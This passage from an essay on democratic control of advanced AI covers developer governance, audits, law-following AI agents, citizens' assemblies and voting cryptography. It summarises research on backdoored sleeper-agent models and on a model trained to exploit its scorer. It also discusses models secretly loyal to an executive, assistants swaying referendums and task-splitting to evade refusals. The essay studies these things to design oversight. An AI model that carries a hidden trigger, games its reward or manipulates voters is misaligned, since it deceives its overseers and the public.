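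The charter gave the board authority over the chief executive, but the company's value lay in its staff and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. If AGI systems did most of the research, a staff walkout would matter much less, and the outcome of a similar dispute might depend on whether those systems obeyed the board or the chief executive.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Before the change, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions, including that the corporation's directors must consider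 only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. But the two boards started with almost the same members, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced a different arrangement in 2023. It gave a special class of shares, with the power to elect directors, to a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust could elect one of five directors at first and a majority within about four years. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their successors after consulting the company. The trustees appoint directors, who appoint the chief executive, and the public has no role in choosing any of them.

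The trust is weak because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a failsafe for an experiment, which is reasonable, since five unelected people could turn out to be foolish or captured. But shareholders are most likely to use it when the trustees are about to cost them a lot of money, which is also when the trust would be most useful to everyone else.

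### Splitting access

A government that buys AI from several suppliers is safer from any one of them. If one developer has trained its models to secretly serve its chief executive, the other developers' models don't share the flaw and may detect it. Forethought recommends using several suppliers for armed forces in particular. This does little to protect citizens from the state, though, because a government with several suppliers can drop one that objects, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

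To restrain the government, the bodies that check it need AI about as good as its own. Suppose a ministry uses a frontier model to draft 4,000 pages of regulations in a week. A legislative committee with an equally capable model could find the paragraph that abolishes a right of appeal, while a committee that relied on six clerks probably couldn't. But a model strong enough for this may also be able to attack computer networks, and each body that can use it gives spies another way to reach it. A legislature might settle for supervised access to a model hosted by somebody else, provided the host cannot read the legislature's questions.

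Some uses of the system are sensitive enough to need more than one person's approval. American nuclear missile officers work in pairs so that neither can launch alone. But the second officer confirms only that the order is genuine, and the president can give that order without anyone's consent. Requiring a second person's approval therefore restrains a leader only if that person can refuse an order she thinks is wrong without losing her job.

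A rule can require officials to get a separate body's approval before they act. Since 1978, American agents who want to wiretap someone inside the country for foreign intelligence have usually needed approval from a special court. Between 1979 and 2012, the court refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders point out that judges had other applications amended or withdrawn, and that agents may not have bothered to file weak ones. For AI, engineers could enforce such a rule by making a server refuse certain jobs until two separate bodies had entered their keys. But a busy agency would make thousands of requests a day, so the second body would have to approve categories of use instead of single requests. An official could then get an improper request through by labeling it as an approved use.

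### Published rules and the people who check them

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution covers only models on general release, and Anthropic says it also trains some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the document. Members of the public can compare the published rules with how the assistant on their phone behaves, but they cannot test a model on a classified network.

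Publishing rules does not prove that a model follows them, and talking to the model may not show whether it does. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

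This evidence is thin because it comes from only four teams and one planted aim, and a developer hiding a real loyalty would presumably work harder to conceal it. Still, the result suggests checking whether a promised outside audit would give the auditor the weights and the training data.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, including the constitution and the criminal law, whoever gives the order. Ordinary alignment doesn't ensure this, because an agent that faithfully does what its user wants will also break the law if the user wants it to. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen". A human employee given the same order might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison.

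The law would have to treat an AI agent as something that can owe duties, without giving it rights. As a rough test, the agent would refuse to do anything it judged would be illegal for a human in the same position. It would not need to report its user or try to stop him, which limits the damage when it misreads the law.

O'Keefe and his co-authors think it is not enough to punish the person who gave the order, especially in government. Officials have various immunities, and a president can pardon subordinates. If an official uses AI to entrench himself illegally and succeeds, nobody may be left who can prosecute him. They therefore want governments to use only law-following agents in sensitive roles, and to establish that an agent is law-following before deploying it.

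An order is often unlawful under one interpretation of the law but lawful under another, so the proposal depends on who interprets the law when the government itself may be breaking it. The agent could defer to the government's lawyers. But in February 2025 President Trump ordered that his and the attorney general's interpretations of law be authoritative for the whole executive branch, so an agent built to follow that order would let the president judge whether his own orders were lawful. The danger is not limited to one president. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal, and an agent that deferred to them would have helped with such interrogations until the department withdrew the main memorandum two years later.

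The model could instead predict how an independent court would rule. This takes the decision away from the party suspected of breaking the law, but it gives influence to whoever trained the model, since training shapes its predictions. An elected government could fairly complain that a private company's engineers were deciding which of its orders were legal. The appeals court in Washington accepted a similar complaint when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. By the court's reasoning, a law-following model from any supplier might count as a security risk.

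The best answer is for the agent to stop and refer a doubtful order to a judge when time allows. American courts do not normally give advice outside a dispute between two parties, but they issue warrants at the request of one side, and Congress could build a procedure on that model. Emergencies would need an exception, and whoever could declare an emergency would then hold much of the power the procedure was supposed to remove.

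### What binds in late 2026

Most of these ideas exist somewhere in a partial form. They differ a good deal in who can enforce them.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Whether a citizen can |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation | Its own directors; the attorneys general of Delaware and California | No |
| Anthropic's trust | The company and some long-standing shareholders | No |
| White House accord | Nobody, under its own terms | No |
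| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, unless a contract says so | No |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | The state's attorney general | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | No, though people can complain to national authorities |

Under Delaware law, a person wealthy enough to own $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to weigh its public purpose.

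President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and has four layers, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each assess whether the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports. The accord states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

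The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, while 31 January 2027 is only a target for the board committees to meet (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord provides for no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose an auditor whose methods suit it. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but its chairman helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to agree standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Citizens can therefore challenge the companies for cooperating too closely, but have no way to make them keep the accord.

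In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see a model during training can catch problems that an annual visit would miss. But the companies can still remove the evaluators, and the pledges do not by themselves entitle them to stop a training run or publish what they find.

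Illinois has gone further than any other American state by making audits compulsory. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It passed the House 110 to 0, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Act requires an annual audit of any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has revenue above $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must publish a redacted version of the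 report.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which mostly means following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the act covers and a negligible share for the largest. Lawmakers added a clause to rule out private lawsuits. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's similar law also bars them, while California's lets certain employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger.

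No part of the Illinois act applies before 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (The National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). Congress could override the audit requirement before then. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would originally have barred states from adding duties on third-party audits. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her party won both chambers in that month's elections, which makes the audits safer, though her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This is a small example of voters affecting AI policy by changing who writes the law.

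The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds products on someone else's model has a right to complain directly to the Commission's AI Office. An ordinary European can complain to a national authority but cannot make the Commission open a case. The act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security, so it restricts companies much more than states.

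### An order to list protesters

Suppose a senior official in an American federal agency tells an AI agent to list everyone who attended a demonstration against the president. The agent is to match photographs of the crowd with driving-licence records, then add home addresses and employers.

Human staff have done similar work. In the late 1960s the US Army had more than a thousand plainclothes agents watching civilian protests and kept files on people who took part. Christopher Pyle, a former army intelligence officer, revealed this in an article in January 1970. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute authorises the records, the person consents, or the records fall within an authorised law-enforcement activity.

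The company's trustees or foundation would never see the official's order, because directors approve contracts and policies, not single requests. They could only have stopped it earlier, by refusing to sell the model for such work. If this supplier's contract forbids the list, the official can use another supplier. A rule requiring two signatures stops him if the second must come from a judge, who will want evidence of a crime, but not if his deputy can sign.

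The published rules would probably require a general-release model to refuse, but the agency may have a version trained for government, and outsiders cannot check what that version does. Auditors under the Illinois act would have no reason to examine it, because the act concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful federal activity. The accord's auditors would be looking for models that misbehave, but the agency's model would be following instructions. European law does not cover an American agency's use of AI at home.

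The remaining safeguard is the model itself. If the official says he wants to know who opposes the president, a law-following agent recognises a breach of the Privacy Act and declines. He could instead say that he is investigating a broken window. The order may then fall within the law-enforcement exception, but a good agent would ask why one window requires 9,000 home addresses and offer to identify the people who stood near it. The official could then divide the job among several agents so that each task looks innocent by itself. One agent extracts faces, a second matches them to licences for what it is told is a missing-persons search, and a third merges two spreadsheets. He could also remove the refusals from an open-weight model and use that.

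People on the list could sue under the Privacy Act only if they knew about it and could prove that it had affected them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that people could not sue over army surveillance merely because it discouraged them from political activity. An AI agent that only declines unlawful orders would not alert the public as Pyle's article did, so a designer who replaces staff with agents also has to replace the whistleblower. The most practical substitute is to record every order in a log that the agency cannot alter and send it to an inspector or a legislative committee that the agency does not control. The log would also expose the divided job, because someone could read the three requests together.

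### Whether limits are enough

If all these safeguards worked, the people at the demonstration would be safe from the list, but they would still have no say over whether the agency should own face-matching AI or what the developer trains next. The rules forbid certain abuses and leave other decisions to the holder. A holder could obey every rule and still build a system that put half the country out of work, sell it to whomever it liked and keep the money.

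Many liberals would reply that citizens need limits on government more than they need control of the agenda. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that people should ask how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. Judith Shklar's essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) put protection from official cruelty ahead of any more ambitious political aim. On this view, most people want to be sure that no official can use AI to put them on a list, silence them or jail them, and have no wish to decide about training runs. These liberals would add that adopting a constitution that binds the government is the most important way a people can exercise sovereignty.

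The reply is right about what to build first, because nobody can safely campaign to change an AI policy if the government may punish them for it. But the point about constitutions applies only to limits that citizens made and can amend. Elected legislators passed the Illinois act, and an elected parliament helped to write Europe's. Anthropic designed its own trust, and six executives and a president signed the accord. If those limits prove too weak, citizens can tighten them only by persuading a legislature to pass a law.

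### The five questions for binding rules

| Question | Company charters, the accord and pledges | Audit and safety laws | Law-following models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | No | Partly: legislators can add duties, but only on matters the law covers | No |
| Equal say | No | Partly, through elections | Only through the laws the model follows |
| Effect | Partly, and untested in a serious conflict since 2023 | Partly in Europe; not yet in Illinois | Potentially large; unproven |
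| Goodwill | Mostly no | Yes for companies; doubtful for the state | Only if the holder cannot retrain the model |
| Durability | Unproven | Unproven | Possibly the best of the three |

Law-following models, which are trained to refuse unlawful orders, do best on durability because their refusals do not depend on anyone needing citizens' work or taxes. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusal out, often cheaply, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law the model follows. The refusals would last only if retraining required the consent of several bodies, each with its own key and some reason to refuse.

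## Letting citizens decide together

Audits, contracts and law-following models can prevent some abuses, but they don't settle what AI is for or who gets it. If citizens are to decide this together, someone has to turn the views of millions of people, most of whom have never considered the question, into an instruction that a government or company must carry out. AI developers and at least one American state have tried the early steps. Making the government or company obey has so far happened mostly outside AI.

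### From a question to a binding act

Suppose a country wants to settle whether companies may sell AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, to children under 16.

Whoever words the question limits what citizens can decide. "How should AI companions protect children?" assumes that children will have them, so a panel asked this can only recommend safeguards. The same problem arises on a larger scale if citizens are asked only how to govern AGI, because that leaves out the question Lazar and Pascal raise in *AGI and Democracy*, whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue it at all. Citizens can set the question themselves. Where the law allows ballot initiatives, they can force a public vote on a question by collecting enough signatures. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019.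 The regional parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

The next choice is who decides. Everyone can vote in a referendum, but few voters will spend a weekend studying AI companions first. In a citizens' assembly, a small group does that work. Organisers usually write to thousands of households, then draw members by lot from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education.

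The size of the group limits how closely it can match the public. For a truly random sample of *n* people, the 95 per cent margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or 8 points for 150 people and 3 for 1,000. If 55 per cent of an informed public would support a ban, a sample of 150 would fail to produce a majority for it about one time in eight. A sample of 1,000 would fail less than one time in a thousand.

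Real assemblies are less representative than this arithmetic suggests. Often only a few in every hundred people invited accept, and people with two jobs or no interest in politics are especially likely to decline. Organisers can correct for age and education, but not easily for willingness to take part. A designer could therefore have 150 people work out a proposal and then put it to a larger vote for approval.

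Members then hear witnesses from different sides, question them and talk in small groups. Whoever picks the witnesses has a lot of influence, which is one reason to give the job to an outside organisation. Ovadya and colleagues compare such organisations to the vendors that supply election systems. After the discussions, a voting rule turns the members' views into a result.

Finally, something must oblige the holder to act. A statute could make the assembly's ban take effect unless parliament voted it down within 60 days, or a contract could let a court enforce the assembly's rules against a company. The commitment can also be temporary. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of decisions that bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. Such a limit reduces the harm a mistaken decision can do, and might make a reluctant holder more willing to accept the commitment.

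### What AI developers have asked the public

Anthropic's 2023 exercise is unusually well documented, so readers can see how much the organisers decided. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers excluded anyone who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI. In pilots, such people had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Excluding them made the data cleaner but left out people whom developers probably hear from least.

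Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that ran the exercise with Anthropic, reduced the statements to 275. They removed duplicates and nonsense, but also a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity and another to deny access to people with criminal records. They had reasons for removing these proposals, since rewriting a model's principles cannot give it a way to contact the police, but participants still could not decide who should have access to the model.

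The researchers then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose one group has two-thirds of the participants. If 95 per cent of that group and 70 per cent of the other agree with a statement, 87 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.67 and fails. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. The rule stops a large group from overriding a small one, but it also leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. Neither "common good first" nor "individual liberty first" was included, although a model still has to act in some way when the common good and individual liberty conflict.

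About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained two small research models, one on each list. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and did as well as the other at language and mathematics. Anthropic admits that it was probably wrong to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Anthropic later used only one of the public's principles in a model on general release, and it was not obliged to use any.

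OpenAI spent $1 million on the same problem in 2023, in ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to bind it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle et al., 2024) briefly describes a method that one of the funded teams worked on, in which a language model drafts a short list of statements that together represent a group's opinions. Roughly, if the list has five places, any fifth of the participants who share a view should get a statement they can support. This avoids the blandness of a consensus rule, but somebody still has to choose between the five statements before training a model on them. Several teams found that people's opinions changed often, so a single consultation may go out of date quickly.

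Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher of public debate, and published the results in *Science* in October 2024. Groups of about five British participants privately wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose a winner through a simulated election. Members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it. Across the project, which involved more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. That preference is modest, but the machine could mediate for thousands of groups at once. The experiments were research, and no official had promised to act on the statements.

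By August 2025 OpenAI was using public views to revise the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models behave. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their rankings with what the rules implied. Where the two differed, staff drafted changes and decided which to accept. They accepted several but refused, for the time being, to let models write political material tailored to particular people, although participants had tended to favour allowing it. OpenAI's caution about mass political persuasion may have been wise, but the company overruled the public on a question about political power, and the participants could not appeal.

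The Collective Intelligence Project has run its Global Dialogues since 2024, asking roughly 1,000 people across dozens of countries about AI in each round. Repeating the survey can show how opinion changes. But if 1,000 people came in equal numbers from 60 countries, each country would have about 17 participants and a margin of error of 24 points. The results can give a rough world average, but they are too imprecise to show much about what people in a single country, such as Kenya, want. The project has no authority over any developer, and no one is required to act on its findings.

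### California and Belgium

Governments have also asked citizens about AI. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, brought together 60 citizens for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. The citizens presented recommendations that no EU institution had to adopt.

California went further in making consultation permanent. Its Engaged California programme began with pilots, including one in 2025 on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, and opened to the whole state in May 2026. It asked Californians how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom said the answers would "inform and guide" policymakers. Anyone could take part in the first phase, so the number of responses can't be used to calculate a margin of error, and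 even a million volunteers can be less representative than 1,000 people chosen at random.

California has since passed a law to keep what Harvard's Ash Center calls the first state-run deliberation programme in the country. According to an analysis for the state legislature, the bill, AB 2103, makes the programme permanent within the Office of Data and Innovation, so that a new governor could not quietly drop it. The recommendations still only inform policy. While the bill was in the legislature, it did not define deliberation or specify any technology. democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California* welcomes this because officials can keep improving the method. The lack of a definition might also let a later administration replace discussion with an online form.

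No citizens' assembly on AI in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had the power to bind a government or a developer.

### Assemblies whose fate is known

Ireland is the usual evidence that citizens' assemblies can change a country's laws. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, recommended same-sex marriage, and in 2015 voters approved it by 62 per cent. A later assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted supported making abortion available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

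The Irish assemblies' recommendations were not binding. Parliament chose which ones to put to voters and left many aside. But the Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so once politicians had called a vote they had to accept the result. Voters also used their own judgement about what the convention recommended: on the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 per cent voted against another of its recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidents.

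President Macron promised to pass the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter" to parliament, to regulators or to a referendum. The convention's 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10 per cent of the proposals as adopted unchanged by March 2021, 37 per cent as modified and 53 per cent as rejected. The government counted more as adopted because it included partial measures. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

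Two American cases come closer to a binding decision. In the first, Michigan's voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to have 13 citizens draw the boundaries of electoral districts. Officials pick the citizens at random from a pool of applicants. Legislators no longer draw the maps and cannot veto them. Courts can still reject them, and in 2023 federal judges rejected 13 Detroit-area districts.

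In 2020 Californians voted 56 to 44 percent for Proposition 24, a privacy law that required a new agency to write rules on automated decisions. The agency completed the rules in September 2025, after weakening its early drafts under pressure from business groups and the governor. Many companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending, have to comply from January 2027. Voters therefore did place a binding duty on companies that use AI, but it takes effect more than six years after the vote.

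Laws in Michigan and California established in advance that the result would count, whereas Macron made his promise in a speech.

### Three voters and no majority

Even a perfectly representative group with full legal authority can lack a collective opinion. Suppose three citizens must decide whether to publish a powerful new model's weights, license the model to approved companies or ban it.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
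|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Publish | License | Ban |
| Ben | License | Ban | Publish |
| Chloe | Ban | Publish | License |

Chloe would prefer that nobody had the model, but she would rather everyone had it than a few favoured companies. Ana and Chloe prefer publishing to licensing, Ana and Ben prefer licensing to a ban, and Ben and Chloe prefer a ban to publishing. Each option loses to another by two votes to one.

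A chair who knows this can get any result she likes by choosing the order of the votes. If she first puts licensing against a ban, licensing wins but then loses to publishing. If she starts with publishing against licensing, publishing wins but then loses to the ban. If she starts with the ban against publishing, the ban wins but then loses to licensing.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of ballots into a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only voters' views of those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Most real groups are less divided than Ana, Ben and Chloe, so it goes too far to conclude, as some people do, that "the will of the people" means nothing. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues found that discussion in deliberative polls tended to bring people's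 rankings closer to a shared scale, for instance from strict to loose regulation, on which such cycles do not occur.

The voting rule and the order of votes should therefore be fixed before anyone knows who will benefit, and the holder should not choose them. Bachmann and colleagues extend this to how much weight each group's views should have. They accept that some groups may deserve more say than others at a given stage of development, but they want those weights to be decided democratically too. A citizens' council advised by experts could perhaps do this, so that a developer cannot override the public by calling the matter technical.

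Some decisions also don't need a single winner. If citizens used ordinary voting to divide time on a public supercomputer between research projects, a majority of 51 per cent could take all of it. A fairer method gives each voter an equal share of the total to allocate to projects she supports. The Swiss city of Aarau has used such a method for a local budget. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) links such methods to more winning projects and better representation of voters. They suit sharing computing time, but cannot help with a decision such as whether to publish a model's weights.

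### Votes that nobody can prove they sold

A developer could lose billions of dollars in a binding vote on AI, so it would have a reason to buy votes. Polling booths make bribery difficult because the buyer cannot see how someone voted. Online voting loses that protection, especially on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers store and anyone can read.

In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a remedy in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, usually shortened to MACI. Each registered voter signs messages with a secret digital key, encrypts them so that only a coordinator can read them, and posts them on the blockchain. A message can either cast a vote or replace the voter's key with a new one. When voting closes, the coordinator goes through the messages in order, ignores any signed with an outdated key and announces the result. The coordinator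 must also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the count is correct without seeing the votes.

Suppose a company offers Ana $100 to vote for its new data centre. She secretly switches to a new key and votes no with it. She then sends a yes vote with her old key, shows that message to the company and collects the money. The yes vote is on the blockchain, but the count ignores it. The company cannot tell whether she had switched keys, so it has little reason to pay for votes.

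This works only against some kinds of pressure. A husband who stands over his wife while she votes can see everything she does. A voter could also sell her key by locking it in a device that both she and the buyer trust. Buterin replied to critics that stopping purely online bribery would already achieve most of the benefit. That is plausible for an online community deciding how to spend its funds, but less reassuring for a national vote on AI. In 2018 the US National Academies concluded that no known technology could guarantee the secrecy, security and verifiability of a ballot sent over the internet.

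According to MACI's documentation, the coordinator cannot delete votes or announce a false tally, but can read every ballot. The project's lead, ctrlc03, acknowledged in *2025 High Level Roadmap and recap* (2025) that the coordinator could therefore help vote buyers, and could also refuse to finish the count. A later change lets voters join each poll with a new key that nobody can link to their original one, and the team planned to divide the coordinator's role among several parties. But the project archived its code repository on 19 August 2026, according to *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*. The software also assumes that someone else has checked that each person has only one key, which for a national vote means an electoral register.

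Mathematical proofs also cover only what the programmer specified. The developer who reported the archiving checked a separate voting system he had built and found that a voter with modified software could vote more than once and produce a valid proof each time. He published the flaw, but voters generally cannot be expected to find one like it.

### What BeTrueCore adds

BeTrueCore, the project behind the phrase that contrasts control over AGI with sovereignty for citizens, would build on MACI. In *Designing Infrastructure Where Exploits Destroy Themselves*, its developers describe up to seven daily actions for each participant: one short proposal, three choices that nominate the best proposals from other people, and three yes-or-no votes on dilemmas drawn from an earlier round. Typing patterns and other biometric checks are meant to keep out bots. According to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that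 AI votes for us*, the result stays locked until 20:00 so that early votes cannot sway later ones. AI agents may look for suspicious patterns but may not vote, whereas Buterin has more recently suggested personal agents that vote for their owners. If participants fail to agree, a partly random process searches for a solution, but it is unclear why anyone should accept it.

*Sovereign Space*, a later post, still calls this plan a theoretical architecture that has not reached a first working product. It specifies version 1.2 of MACI, but that version's documentation page directs readers to version 3 as more secure and stable. A corrupt coordinator could not alter the count, as the developers say. But in version 1.2 the coordinator can read the votes, so the developers' promise that no one is watching would be false.

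The bigger problem is that each person's vote would count for between 1 and 9 units, depending on a score for knowledge, ethics and moral judgement that the system recalculates every 30 days. *The Reputation Wallet* defends this weighting as an improvement on blockchain votes in which people with more money get more votes, and it may be. But if ten people in a community of 100 have a weight of 9 and everybody else has a weight of 1, the ten have 90 units, as many as the other 90 people combined.

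John Stuart Mill also wanted extra votes for the educated, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), but he thought people should be able to see why someone had them. BeTrueCore would hide the formula and each person's score behind cryptographic proofs. A citizen with a low score could not compare it with her neighbour's, or show a court that the formula had measured agreement instead of moral judgement. Whoever wrote the formula would have more power than any voter. Without the weights, the rest of BeTrueCore could give citizens an equal say, as long as each person had only one account.

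Even with equal votes, nothing in the design connects the result to an AI system. Code on a blockchain can automatically release money held on the same blockchain, but a frontier model's weights are on a company's or a government's servers, and the people who run those servers can ignore even a perfectly verified result. A law could make the result binding, but it could do the same for a count of paper ballots.

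### Whether citizens know enough

An old objection to letting citizens decide together is that most people know too little about AI. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed that a majority's accuracy depends heavily on whether each voter does slightly better or slightly worse than a coin toss. If 151 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 89 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, it will be right only 11 per cent of the time.

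Good briefing can move people across that line. Deliberative polls test participants before and after they hear evidence, and the participants usually learn a good deal. Legislators are not AI experts either, and they rely on staff and witnesses in much the same way. Many of the hardest questions about AI also concern which risks are worth taking, and engineers have no special authority on that.

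The objection is stronger when a decision is urgent or secret. Officials and OpenAI settled the delay to GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks, while an assembly takes months. A government also will not show 150 members of the public a working method for attacking power stations. Citizens could instead decide in advance how dangerous a model has to be before its release needs approval. Officials would apply that standard to each model, and a smaller group of citizens with security clearance could check their work.

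### When participation is decoration

Whoever controls AGI may consult the public because consultation looks good and requires little of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and California each kept the right to ignore the answers, and in France even a president's public promise did not protect most of the participants' work. People who give up their weekends and see no result may trust the next invitation less.

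Ovadya and colleagues reply that these imperfect efforts build the knowledge and capacity that more powerful ones will need. That is a reasonable defence of experiments in 2023, when nobody had tried to turn a thousand people's opinions into training data, but a weaker defence of later ones. Between its 2023 grants and its 2025 survey, OpenAI progressed from paying for experiments to changing its rules, but it still made the final decision on every change.

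People can protect themselves by asking, before they take part, who must respond to the result, by what date, and what happens if nobody does. If the organiser cannot name a decision that the result might reverse, the exercise is probably research or publicity. Research can be worth doing, as long as the organiser describes it honestly.

### When AI shapes the opinions being counted

A vote gives citizens little control if the holder's AI has told them what to think. Early trials were fairly reassuring. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed experiments in which messages from GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 points. Tailoring a message to its reader made no significant difference in the three studies that tested this.

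More recent evidence is more worrying. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British participants. They found that developers could make models much more persuasive by training them for it, and that the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

A small effect on voters can change the result of a close referendum. Suppose 40 per cent of voters consult the same assistant beforehand, and it moves one in 20 of them from yes to no. Then 2 per cent of all voters switch, which turns a 51 to 49 win for yes into a 49 to 51 loss. If the referendum would restrict the company that owns the assistant, the company has a reason to want that shift, and voters may never find out that the assistant caused it.

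The usual reply is that voters have always faced persuasion and that opponents can use AI too. This helps if both sides have systems of similar quality and reach, but not if one side owns the assistant on everybody's phone. Assemblies offer better protection than open online votes because their members can meet in person, hear named witnesses whom both sides can question, and vote on paper. Online consultations may also count AI responses as people's. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys like a human and passed 99.8 per cent of the checks intended to catch careless or automated respondents.

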